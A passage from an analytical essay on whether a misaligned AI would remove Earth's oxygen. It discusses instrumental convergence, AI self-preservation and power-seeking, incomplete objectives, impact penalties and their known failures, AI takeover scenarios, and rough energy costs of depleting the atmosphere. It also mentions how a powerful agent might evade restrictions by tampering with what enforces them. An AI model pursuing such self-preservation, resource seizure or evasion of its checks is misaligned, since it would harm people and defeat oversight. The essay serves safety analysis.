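Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem with this power-seeking helper that people have with the paperclip AI. The helper would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the helper on. It can safely use research AIs, which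 don't seize resources, and everything else it obtains comes from voluntary trade. Gans concludes that the AI's existence can't make people worse off.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could simply tell its helper to hand over the resources and then shut down. He answers with Bostrom's argument that the helper can never be sure its job is finished, so it keeps itself running and continues to accumulate power. Oddly, this makes Gans's argument depend on Bostrom's. If a small downside is enough to make an AI stop checking, then the paperclip AI could build a helper that stops too, and it would have less reason to limit itself.

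The assumption about specialized helpers is the weakest part of Gans's argument. He concedes that the result fails if an AI can improve itself and remain committed to its original goal, and he says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. It also seems easier for the AI to copy itself. Bostrom observes that software agents can easily make exact duplicates of themselves. A copy with the same goal has no conflict of interest with the original, at least if the goal is about the number of paperclips in the world and not about which copy makes them. The AI could run many copies and let them learn to acquire resources together.

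Even if Gans is right about power, his conclusion about people's welfare doesn't cover by-products, because his model leaves out pollution. An AI that bought all its land and electricity honestly could still heat the oceans, which would harm everyone, including the people who sold it the land.

### Many aims and no long-term goal

So far, we have assumed that the AI has one goal and pursues it for as long as it takes. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also starts by assuming that the agent has a final goal "that extends some way into the future". But it is "not obvious" that an advanced AI would have long-term goals at all, according to an AI Impacts post about whether an AI could kill everyone without too great a loss to itself. Without such goals, the AI would have less reason to control as many resources as possible.

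The same post puts the working life of specialized AI chips at about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. An AI whose goals all end this week has no reason to build its own chip industry, let alone a Dyson swarm.

Language models make this objection more concrete. Tarsney describes them as not particularly agentic on their own. Developers turn one into an agent by adding software around it. A user states an objective, the model plans how to achieve it, and the software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. The objective therefore comes from the user and can end with the task. Whatever the model picked up from human text might then amount to many weak tendencies, each of which matters only in some situations.

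Tarsney also gives a reason this might not last. A system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labour, so developers have a strong incentive to build more agentic systems. These systems are likely to be given long tasks. But a company that wants an AI to run a factory for a year doesn't need it to care about the state of the solar system in a thousand years, and it isn't clear that training it for year-long tasks would make it care about that.

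A common reply is that a single open-ended aim is enough to keep an AI seeking resources, however many modest aims it also has. Suppose it has 99 aims that it can satisfy completely, each worth at most 1 point, and one open-ended aim worth a thousandth of a point per unit of resources. A million units are then worth 1,000 points, about ten times as much as all the other aims together. The AI would gain overall by acquiring them even if doing so ruined everything else it valued. This is Thorstad's rapid swamping, and it can happen however small the weight of the open-ended aim, provided enough resources are available.

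But the reply also depends on how much value extra resources add, not just on the aim having no upper limit. Suppose the same aim is worth a thousandth of a point times the natural logarithm of the resources. Its value still rises without limit, but a million units now bring only 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.014 points. The AI wouldn't give up even one of its other aims for that. It might still use resources that nobody needed, since only the open-ended aim would have a use for them. That would matter for an empty asteroid, but much less for a planet that several of the AI's other aims depend on.

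The calculation also adds all the aims together, as if the AI weighed them all whenever it acted. Tendencies that appear only in certain contexts may never affect the same decision. An open-ended aim would have to be active while the AI made its plans, outweigh the others and last as long as the project. Bostrom expects a rational agent to protect its final goals from change, and Gallow also found some bias towards preserving them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, an AI that started to dismantle a planet might drop that goal partway through without being irrational. The dismantling could still continue if the project's machines were able to run without the AI.

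## Does the goal protect what it does not mention?

An AI could ruin the air even if it wanted no more resources than its task needs. If its objective leaves out some features of the world, the AI has no reason to avoid changing them when doing so helps even slightly. Turner quotes a warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". This can happen even when the goal has a definite end, so such a goal offers less protection than it seems to.

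### Russell's catalyst

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines asking a superintelligent machine to reverse the ocean acidification caused by carbon dioxide. The machine, whose instructions mention acidity but not air, develops a catalyst that sets off a very fast reaction between the ocean and the atmosphere. The oceans recover, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air and people slowly suffocate.

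Russell doesn't say what the reaction is, and losing a quarter of the oxygen wouldn't lead to the ending he gives the story. Sea-level air would then hold about as much oxygen as air now does at 2,400 metres, a little higher than Mexico City. But the story is about objectives, and a larger fraction would fix the error.

Russell's general rule is that if you leave something you care about out of an objective, the machine will often find a solution that sets it to "an extreme value". If a self-driving car is told to reach the airport as fast as possible, it will drive at 180 miles per hour. If engineers add the speed limit, it will swerve through traffic to stay at exactly that speed. They can keep adding considerations until the car drives sensibly, because simulators and test drives show them what they forgot. Russell worries that nobody will get a second try at correcting the objective of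 a machine that acts on the whole planet.

### A shared budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this rule for a model in which a person values several attributes of the world but the robot's objective covers only some of them. A shared constraint limits all the attributes, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value.

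To prove this, suppose the world had settled with a missing attribute still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed budget on one that counts towards its score. The score would rise, so the world could not have settled.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this affects people. An AI divides 100 units of a resource between machinery, *m*, and breathable air, *a*. People want both, and a shortage of either hurts more the worse it gets, so let their welfare be ln *m* + ln *a*. The AI's objective is *m* alone.

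| Machinery (the AI's score) | Air | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

At first the AI makes people better off. At 90 units of machinery, their welfare is back where it started, and with more machinery it falls without limit. The last step in the table raises the AI's score by 1 percent and removes 99 percent of the remaining air.

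Something similar happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a company that recommends online content. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but its system optimizes only the first two. The total value rises for a while and then drops, whichever two attributes the company picks. They prove that any incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. Changing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

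The theorem depends on the common budget. If a task doesn't compete with the air for anything, a lower oxygen level adds nothing to the AI's score, and the proof fails. The theorem doesn't establish whether curing the oceans would compete with the air, because that depends on chemistry. It also assumes that the robot keeps optimizing until it can't raise its score any further. An AI that stopped at 50 units of machinery would have left people better off, so anything that makes an AI stop early also protects the air.

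Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call the general worry "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extinction-level version is the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and they don't estimate how much optimization would lead to extinction.

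They argue that a model built to test the hypothesis must, among other things, let an agent dismantle almost any part of its environment and must not have concepts such as "human" or "harm" built in as basic pieces. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to fail the second requirement, because every attribute in it is by definition something the person values. Their theorem explains how an omission could lead to disaster, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a real AI is to cause disaster this way.

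### Wouldn't it know that people need oxygen?

A common reply is that a machine clever enough to design the catalyst would know that people breathe oxygen. In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a *Nature* review of Russell's book, Leslie (2019) wrote of the catalyst and similar examples, "One struggles to identify any intelligence here."

Turner answers that an AI may well know what people wanted and still not do it. In the case above, the AI could predict people's welfare perfectly at every step, but it would still choose the bottom row because its objective is the amount of machinery. That knowledge might even help it foresee who will try to stop the reaction.

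Russell and Leslie disagree partly about what "intelligent" means. Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, whatever they are. In an excerpt on Book Marks, Leslie calls Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent", and he seems to expect intelligence to include some good sense about which objectives are worth achieving. A machine without that good sense would not count as intelligent in Leslie's sense, but it could still use up the oxygen.

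So the reply fails against a machine whose only objective is a target for ocean acidity. But developers train today's language models on human text and then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who sees a plan that would suffocate everyone will mark it down, so training favours plans that leave the air alone, even though no programmer wrote "oxygen" into an objective.

Contracts between people also leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes how people who work under them naturally count the costs of acts their community considers wrongful. The paper argues that aligning AI will inevitably require technical tools that let it do the same. Training on human judgements is at least a crude tool of this kind, and I'd be surprised if an AI trained this way gave the air no weight at all.

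Human judgements only protect against harms that people notice, though. If a plan describes the catalyst and nobody realises that it consumes oxygen, the plan gets full marks. An AI might also learn to avoid plans that look harmful rather than plans that are harmful. Or it might learn good judgement about ordinary requests but fail to apply it to an action unlike anything in its training.

How much weight the AI gives to air matters too. Suppose training leads the AI in the example to maximize ln *m* + *w* × ln *a*, where *w* is that weight. It then leaves 100*w*/(1 + *w*) units of air. With a weight of 0.01, that is about 1 unit. If people need 40 units to survive, the weight has to be at least 0.67. If the AI instead maximizes *m* + *w* × *a*, it leaves no air at any weight below 1. An AI can therefore give air some weight and still leave too little of it. A firm rule never to go below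 40 units would work better, provided that somebody thinks of it and the AI follows it.

The claim about oxygen fails at this point if training teaches the AI to give breathable air enough weight, and the AI still does so when it evaluates actions that no human judge ever considered.

### Correcting the objective along the way

Russell told the journalist Fortson that an AI's goal should simply be to "be helpful to humans", rather than a fixed objective. The AI would have to work out what that means by asking questions and observing people. If it isn't sure whether people would object to losing a quarter of their oxygen, it has a reason to ask before it releases the catalyst.

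Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a related remedy, in which people revise the AI's objective at regular intervals. In the example, people could tell the AI to stop once machinery reached 50 units. The two researchers prove that revisions can keep making people better off, but only if the AI doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, and leaves them able to revise the objective. Russell's catalyst would break the speed condition, since the reaction might be over before anyone measured the oxygen.

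### Penalties for changing the world

Another remedy is an impact penalty, which lowers the AI's score for changing the world more than its task requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot could keep every attribute outside its objective constant, any gain in its score would be a real gain for people. This is hard to do for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. They cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the likely states of the world with and without the AI, and to penalize the AI heavily for the difference.

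Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the situation after the AI acts with a baseline, such as the situation if it had done nothing. For each possible state *x* of the world, let A(*x*) be how easily the AI could reach that state after acting, and B(*x*) how easily it could do so from the baseline. Both run from 0, for a state it can't reach, to 1, for the state it is already in. With N possible states, the penalty is

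(1/N) × Σₓ max(B(*x*) − A(*x*), 0).

Breaking a vase adds to the penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, and using up the oxygen would add far more.

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are extra goals that the AI doesn't pursue but has to remain about as able to pursue as before. The AI's score for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

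R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ wᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

R is the reward for the task itself. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the AI could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. wᵢ is the weight of auxiliary goal *i*, and λ scales the whole penalty. The absolute value penalizes the AI for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which is meant to discourage it from seeking power.

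Suppose an AI has to stop its machines from rusting. It gets a reward of 1 for removing the oxygen and 0.9 for painting the machines, and it also has three equally weighted auxiliary goals. The numbers are again invented.

| Auxiliary goal | Ability after doing nothing | Ability after removing the oxygen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a wood fire burning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Raise a flock of sheep | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
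| Keep a steel bridge standing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The average change is 0.67. If painting causes an average change of 0.05, the AI prefers to paint when λ is greater than about 0.16. If λ is greater than 18, even painting scores below zero, so the AI does nothing. The designers have to choose a λ between these values, and for a real task they wouldn't have a table.

The result also depends on the auxiliary goals. If they are goals like calculating the digits of pi or mining asteroids, removing the oxygen would hardly change the AI's abilities, because computers and mining robots don't need oxygen. Q also measures the AI's abilities, not people's. If the AI could easily put the oxygen back and breed new sheep from stored cells, its ability to raise sheep would fall only a little. The people would still be dead, but the penalty would reflect their deaths only if some auxiliary goal depended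 on those particular people.

### What the tests found

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one standard gridworld, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it back out. A successful penalty makes the agent take a slightly longer route. Turner reports that attainable utility preservation produced cautious but effective behaviour in gridworlds even when the auxiliary goals were random, and so carried no information about what the designers wanted.

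Turner and colleagues then moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and a careless agent can easily destroy them. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, though not all.

Researchers later tried to explain why such penalties should help. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 giving an agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Turner's 2022 thesis treats the problem as a game in which the AI doesn't know its true objective at first and a person reveals it later. To do well, the AI has to keep a range of plausible objectives achievable until then. This gives the AI a good reason not to use up the oxygen, but the argument depends on the person eventually revealing the right objective and the AI then following it.

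All of this is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a powerful agent could get around restrictions by acting through people, building other agents or tampering with whatever enforces the restrictions. An ordinary gridworld agent can't do any of these things. Its penalty is part of the program that runs the simulation, and no move on the grid can change that program.

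### Known failures

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and each obvious choice causes problems. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the penalty includes changes the AI didn't cause. The AI might then try to stop people from lighting fires, because fires use oxygen.

If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the AI never acted, the AI can lower its penalty by undoing its own good work. After collecting its reward for reversing ocean acidification, it would have a reason to let the oceans turn acidic again. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the restored oceans become part of the new baseline. But any damage already done becomes part of the baseline too. If the catalyst is already in the water, doing nothing lets the reaction continue, and stopping it counts as an impact.

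Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If an AI that runs a space station's oxygen supply does nothing, the crew suffocates, so keeping them alive counts as a large change under the penalty. Designers could choose a different default, such as running the supply as before, but then they need to know in advance which default is safe in every situation the AI might face.

Russell's example is also difficult because the task itself requires an enormous change. Restoring the acidity of every ocean would affect a huge number of auxiliary goals, whether or not it used any oxygen. A penalty strong enough to rule out the catalyst might rule out every method of restoring the oceans, and a weaker penalty might allow the catalyst. To distinguish the wanted change from the unwanted one, the designers would again have to specify what people care about, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

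Scale makes all of this harder. Nobody can list every possible state of the Earth, and an estimate based on a sample of goals can be no more accurate than the AI's predictions of what its actions will do. The formulas also apply to only one AI at a time, so a million AIs could each stay within a small limit on impact and together do serious damage to the air.

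## Is removing the oxygen worth its cost?

Even if every protection failed and an AI placed no value on the air, it would have no reason to remove the oxygen unless doing so saved more resources than it used. Tegmark gave no figures for either amount, but standard physical data are enough for a rough estimate of both. The inputs below are round numbers, but the two amounts are so far apart that more precise inputs would hardly change the answer.

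### What oxygen does to steel

Rust forms when iron meets both oxygen and water. On wet steel, iron atoms dissolve at one spot and leave electrons behind:

Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻.

The electrons travel through the metal to another spot, where oxygen and water take them up:

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻.

The dissolved iron then reacts with more oxygen and settles as rust. Without oxygen, there is almost nothing to take up the electrons, so the iron nearly stops dissolving. That's why power-station operators remove oxygen from their boiler water. The charged particles also need water to move from one spot to the other, so steel lasts very well in dry air. Clean steel rusts quickly only above roughly 60 percent relative humidity, though salt lowers that threshold.

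An AI can therefore stop rust by taking away either ingredient, and it only has to do so at the surface of the metal.

Removing the oxygen wouldn't end all corrosion. Acids attack steel without it, because hydrogen ions can take electrons from the iron in place of oxygen, and some bacteria in oxygen-free mud corrode buried pipes. But oxygen also makes rubber brittle, eats into hot metal and feeds fires.

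The best-known estimate of the total cost of corrosion comes from NACE International, a professional association of corrosion engineers. In 2016 it put the cost, including prevention as well as damage, at $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the world's economic output in 2013. NACE also estimated that owners could save 15 to 35 percent of that cost with existing methods. To favor the case for removing the oxygen, we can assume that doing so would save an AI the full 3.4 percent.

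### The oxygen budget

The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg of oxygen, or more than two tonnes above every square metre of the Earth's surface. Plants and plankton release roughly 300 billion tonnes a year, enough to replace all of it in about 4,000 years, but respiration and decay use up almost exactly as much. The astrophysicists Balbi and Frank (2023) explain that the lasting gain depends on how much dead organic matter is buried before it decays. Reactions with minerals and volcanic gases remove oxygen. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held less than one part per million of oxygen.

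A planet like ours can exist without oxygen in its air, but people couldn't live on it and would be in danger long before the oxygen ran out.

| Share of the oxygen removed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17% | Fires become hard to light and keep alight |
| 28% | Paper no longer burns in open air |
| 50% | Sea-level air has as little oxygen as the highest permanent town, at about 5,100 metres in Peru |
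| 67% | Sea-level air has as little oxygen as the summit of Everest |

The first two rows come from experiments that Balbi and Frank describe, in which fire became unreliable below about 18 percent oxygen and failed at about 16 percent. Air is now 21 percent oxygen. Since the nitrogen stays behind, an AI would have to remove 17 percent of the oxygen to lower the concentration to 18 percent. Nearly everyone outside a sealed shelter would die at some level between those in the last two rows.

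To stop rust, an AI would have to go much further. In still, neutral water, steel rusts at a rate roughly proportional to the dissolved oxygen, so cutting the rate by 99 percent means removing about 99 percent of the oxygen. The AI would also have to keep oxygen out of the air afterward, because any algae and plants that survived would go on releasing it.

### Binding it to rock

Rusting iron takes oxygen out of the air, but an AI would first have to make the iron from ore, which is mostly iron already combined with oxygen. If it splits the ore with electricity, it releases as much oxygen as the iron will take back when it rusts. If it smelts the ore with coal, the ore's oxygen leaves as carbon dioxide, and once the iron has rusted, the net effect is the same as burning the coal.

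Rusting also uses very little oxygen. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, and if all of it rusted away, it would take up about a thousandth of one percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

To remove oxygen for good, the AI needs material that can still absorb some. The most plentiful is probably the ferrous iron in basalt, the dark volcanic rock of the ocean floor. Ferrous iron has combined with some oxygen but can take more:

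4FeO + O₂ → 2Fe₂O₃.

By mass, this takes 9 kg of ferrous oxide for each kilogram of oxygen. Basalt is about 10 percent ferrous oxide, so each kilogram of oxygen needs 90 kg of rock. For the whole atmosphere that comes to

1.2 × 10¹⁸ × 90 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ kg,

or a layer of basalt about 70 metres thick around the entire planet. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of material of every kind each year. At that rate, the job would take about a million years.

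Solid rock reacts only at its surface, so the AI would also have to grind it. Grinding hard rock to about a tenth of a millimetre typically takes 20 kilowatt-hours a tonne, or 8 × 10²⁴ joules in total. Humanity uses on the order of 10¹³ watts, according to *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026), and at that rate would need about 25,000 years to supply the energy. The reaction gives off more than twice the energy that grinding takes, but it does so slowly and at low temperatures, which makes the heat hard to use.

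Oxygen could also be removed without rock, by reacting it with nitrogen and water to form dilute nitric acid. At low concentrations the reaction releases free energy, so it could in principle run on its own, but it is extremely slow without a catalyst. In their 1923 textbook on thermodynamics, the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall hoped that no catalyst would ever arise in nature. A rough calculation of the equilibrium suggests that the reaction could use up about nine tenths of the oxygen before it stopped.

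This method would take by far the least effort, if such a catalyst can exist and work at the scale of an ocean. Like Russell's catalyst, it would set off a reaction between the sea and the air. But the reaction would leave the oceans about as acidic as stomach acid, and dilute nitric acid attacks ordinary steel, so this would be a very bad way for an AI to protect its machines from corrosion.

### Liquefying it

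Industry already separates oxygen from air by cooling the air until it turns liquid. Oxygen condenses at −183 °C. Making a kilogram of liquid oxygen takes roughly 2 megajoules in a modern plant, against a physical minimum of about 0.8. For the whole atmosphere,

1.2 × 10¹⁸ × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ J.

That is as much energy as humanity would use in 7,600 years at its present rate, or as much as reaches the Earth as sunlight in a little over five months.

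The AI then has to store the liquid. Spread over the Earth's surface, it would be about 2 metres deep, and sunlight would boil it away in under a month. In tanks a kilometre deep, it would cover about a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt.

Even good tanks let heat in. If one watt leaks through each square metre of their tops and bottoms, the total is about 2 × 10¹² watts. Moving that heat from −183 °C back to room temperature takes at least 2.3 joules of work for each joule of heat, so the refrigerators would need about 5 × 10¹² watts for as long as the AI wanted the oxygen to stay liquid. That is half the power human society uses. If an industry the size of ours loses 3.4 percent of its power to corrosion, preventing the corrosion would save only 3.4 × 10¹¹ watts, about a fifteenth of what the refrigerators would use.

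Deeper tanks or better insulation would reduce this, and a superintelligence could presumably do much better than these assumptions. But the stored oxygen would still return to the air if the cooling failed for long enough.

Photosynthesis would keep producing oxygen, and removing it would take more energy. If photosynthesis continued at its present rate, liquefying the 300 billion tonnes of new oxygen produced every year would take 2 × 10¹³ watts, more than all of human society uses. Much of the plant life would die without oxygen, so the real figure would be lower, but the AI would probably find it easier to kill the rest than to keep liquefying the oxygen it produced.

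### Lifting it off the planet

Sending the oxygen into space avoids the problem of storing it. An object has to leave the Earth at 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the planet's gravity, which takes 6.3 × 10⁷ joules for each kilogram. The minimum for all the oxygen is

1.2 × 10¹⁸ × 6.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ J.

This energy equals about 14 years of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but the Sun gives off that much in 0.2 seconds. The project would therefore make no sense for an AI limited to the Earth's sunlight, but it would use only a small part of the energy available to one that had surrounded the Sun with collectors.

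The minimum also leaves out all practical losses. Chemical rockets would be hopeless, since nearly all of a rocket's mass at launch is fuel and oxidizer, and the exhaust from the early part of the flight stays in the atmosphere. An electric launcher could do better, but it would have to throw the oxygen up through the remaining air or first carry it above most of that air. Any energy lost on the way would heat the planet. If the AI lost as much energy as it put into the oxygen, it would have to spread the work over about 200 years to keep the extra heat below a tenth of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

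### How long until it pays off?

The simplest way to compare costs and savings is to ask how long the AI would have to wait before it had saved as much energy as it spent. If removal takes an energy *E*, the AI's industry on Earth uses a power *P*, and corrosion wastes a fraction *f* of it, the payback time is

*T* = *E* / (*f* × *P*).

Take an industry that uses 10¹³ watts, as ours does, and set *f* at 3.4 percent.

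| Method | Energy | Time to supply it with 10¹³ W | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinding basalt | 8 × 10²⁴ J | 25,000 years | 730,000 years |
| Liquefying the oxygen | 2.4 × 10²⁴ J | 7,600 years | 220,000 years |
| Lifting it into space | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 240,000 years | 7 million years |

The table leaves out storage and losses. The second method never becomes worthwhile at this scale if the refrigerators use close to the power estimated above.

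Saving 3.4 percent of economic output might save more or less than 3.4 percent of the energy, but the difference hardly matters here. Even if the AI saved ten times as much, because it also avoided fires and the slow decay of plastics, the shortest time in the table needed to recover the energy used would still be 22,000 years. An AI that discounts the future even slightly wouldn't wait that long.

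A stronger objection is that an AI's industry could grow much larger than ours. To recover the energy spent on liquefaction in a century, the industry would have to use 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,200 times what people use now. To recover the energy spent lifting the oxygen into space in the same time, it would have to use 7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 70,000 times what people use now. An industry that started at the size of ours and doubled every year would reach the first level in about 11 years and the second in about 16. Nobody knows whether machines could multiply that fast on Earth, but physics doesn't obviously rule it out.

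The 7 × 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat is four times the sunlight that reaches the whole planet, so the Earth's surface would be far too hot for people by the time lifting the oxygen was worthwhile on these terms. Even if the AI then removed the oxygen, the heat would already have killed them.

### Cheaper ways to stop rust

The calculation so far compares removal with putting up with corrosion. An AI could also do what engineers already do.

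Paint keeps water and oxygen away from steel. Zinc does too, and it also corrodes in place of the steel where the coating is scratched. A zinc coating often lasts for decades outdoors, though salt and polluted air shorten its life.

Oxygen helps protect machines made of stainless steel, aluminium or titanium. Stainless steel contains at least about 10.5 percent chromium, which forms a thin oxide film that seals the surface. If the film is scratched, it grows back, usually with oxygen from the air or water. Aluminium and titanium are protected in a similar way.

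Steel needs moisture to rust, so drying the air around it prevents rust as effectively as removing the oxygen would. Operators of the Akashi Kaikyō suspension bridge in Japan blow dry air through its main cables. An AI could similarly dry the air inside its factories.

If some equipment can't tolerate any oxygen, the AI can put it in a sealed building filled with nitrogen. The world's buildings have about 250 billion square metres of floor space. With 3-metre ceilings, they contain about 2 × 10¹¹ kg of oxygen in total, less than one five-millionth of what is in the atmosphere. Removing it would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ joules, even if it took as much energy per kilogram as making liquid oxygen. Human society uses that much energy in half a day. If leaks meant the buildings needed new nitrogen once a year, keeping them filled would take about 0.1 percent of human society's power. By comparison,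 corrosion costs 3.4 percent of world GDP.

Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that engineers can already design machines to work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Space has no moisture and almost no oxygen, though there are traces in low orbits. If the Earth's air were a problem for an AI, it could put its next factory in space, although radiation and launch costs would be new problems.

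All of these methods have limits. Paint wears off machines that dig, and a mine or a fleet of ships can't run inside a nitrogen-filled hall. But an AI can use them to protect one machine at a time, and each protected machine is useful straight away. Removing the oxygen brings little benefit until most of it is gone, and it takes just as much work even if the AI needs to protect only a few machines.

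Better technology doesn't clearly favour removal either. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can reduce. Preventing rust has no comparable minimum, because the AI could build with materials that don't rust.

### What machines would lose

Oxygen is also useful to industry. Balbi and Frank argue that a planet probably needs at least 18 percent oxygen in its air before its inhabitants can develop advanced technology. Early metalworkers burned wood and charcoal in open air to melt copper at 1,083 °C and iron at 1,535 °C. People also burned fuel to fire bricks and later to power the industrial revolution. Balbi and Frank extend the argument to "artificial or post-biological life", which wouldn't need to breathe but would, they think, still need atmospheric oxygen for large-scale industry.

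If that is right, an AI that removed the oxygen would cripple itself. But most of their evidence concerns how a civilization gets started, when it has no other good source of intense heat. They acknowledge that focused starlight, geothermal energy or natural nuclear reactions could supply heat without fire, but they consider combustion more practical because it is portable and easy to master. These advantages matter much less to an AI that already has solar panels and electric furnaces. Modern industry can melt steel with electricity instead of fire.

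Oxygen would still be useful to an AI. Jet engines, gas turbines and most existing furnaces burn fuel in air, so an AI that took over today's industry would have to replace them before it removed the oxygen. Balbi and Frank note that liquid oxygen is the most common oxidizer for rockets, which an ambitious AI would presumably want. It could keep a supply in tanks, as launch sites do now. The ozone layer, which forms from ordinary oxygen, would be harder to replace. Without it, much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and damage paint and plastics, so an AI that removed the oxygen to protect its outdoor machines would then have to shield them from sunlight.

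None of this rules out removal by an AI that has finished building an electric economy. Before then, losing combustion would be a large additional setback when the AI is least able to handle it.

### Oxygen lost as a by-product

An AI might also run down the oxygen without meaning to, in which case payback times are irrelevant.

Critch and Krueger worry about any AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop, which they call *prepotent*. People need water and food and can survive only within narrow limits of oxygen, temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can work under a much wider range of conditions. Critch and Krueger accept that any particular way of making the Earth uninhabitable is unlikely, but they think a large, lasting change is much more likely to break at least one of the many conditions people need. They compare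 the result to a planet chosen at random, which people almost certainly couldn't live on.

The comparison leaves out that an AI would start with the Earth as it is, and that some conditions would take far more effort to change than others. The oxygen supply is among the most stable because the stock is so large compared with anything that uses it up.

Nevertheless, oxygen appears in some of the best-known stories of this kind. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a forum post from 2021, companies hand their management and engineering over to AI to avoid falling behind. The automated companies start trading mostly with each other and form a "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers. People depend on it too much to shut it down. The production web eventually depletes resources that are "critical to human survival but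 non-critical to machines", and the post gives farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen as examples.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with the same three examples. In its version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human executives. No company sets out to harm anyone, but none has a commercial reason to protect people once it stops needing them. An economy could plausibly ignore its side effects this way. But neither version explains what uses up the oxygen, and it's hard to find anything that would do so quickly.

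Suppose the machines cover all the land with solar panels and poison the sea, so that all photosynthesis stops. Dead plants and soil would then use up oxygen as they decay. Living things, soils and frozen ground contain at most about 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and each kilogram of carbon takes up 2.7 kg of oxygen. Their decay would therefore use at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ kg of oxygen, or 0.9 percent of the supply. After that, only rocks and volcanic gases would absorb oxygen, at perhaps 300 million tonnes a year, so removing half the supply would take about another 2 million years.

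People would run out of food within a few years at most, so hunger would kill them roughly a million times sooner than a lack of oxygen would.

The AI might burn the plants rather than leave them to rot. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would consume the biosphere because it contains a lot of energy. Burning everything alive would yield about 2 × 10²² joules, which is as much energy as human society uses in around 70 years, or as much as reaches the Earth as sunlight in a day and a half. An AI short of energy might want it, but the burning would use up only 0.1 percent of the oxygen.

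Fossil fuels don't contain enough carbon either. Even by a generous estimate, they hold 10,000 billion tonnes, most of which nobody can currently extract at a profit, and burning it all would use up about 2 percent of the oxygen. The only large enough store of fuel is the ancient organic carbon spread thinly through shale and other sedimentary rock, which is about twenty times what it would take to use up all the oxygen. Digging up and burning shale on a planetary scale could make the air unbreathable. It would also replace much of the oxygen with carbon dioxide, so people would face deadly heat and toxic levels of carbon dioxide long before the oxygen got low.

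An AI that mines rock to build its machines might even add oxygen to the air. A kilogram of crushed basalt absorbs about 11 grams of oxygen as its iron reacts. Using electricity to refine the same kilogram completely into metals and silicon releases about 440 grams. So an industry that refined only about a fortieth of the rock it dug up would release as much oxygen as the rest absorbed.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a later story that avoids these difficulties and doesn't involve removing the oxygen. In a robot economy, solar panels and other infrastructure earn more than crops, so the robots cover the farmland with them. Toxic pollution that doesn't harm machines increases in some regions, and most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects. The story still requires an economy that nobody can restrain,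 but the physical part is easy to believe, because covering farmland with panels would end its harvests within a season.

### When the example holds

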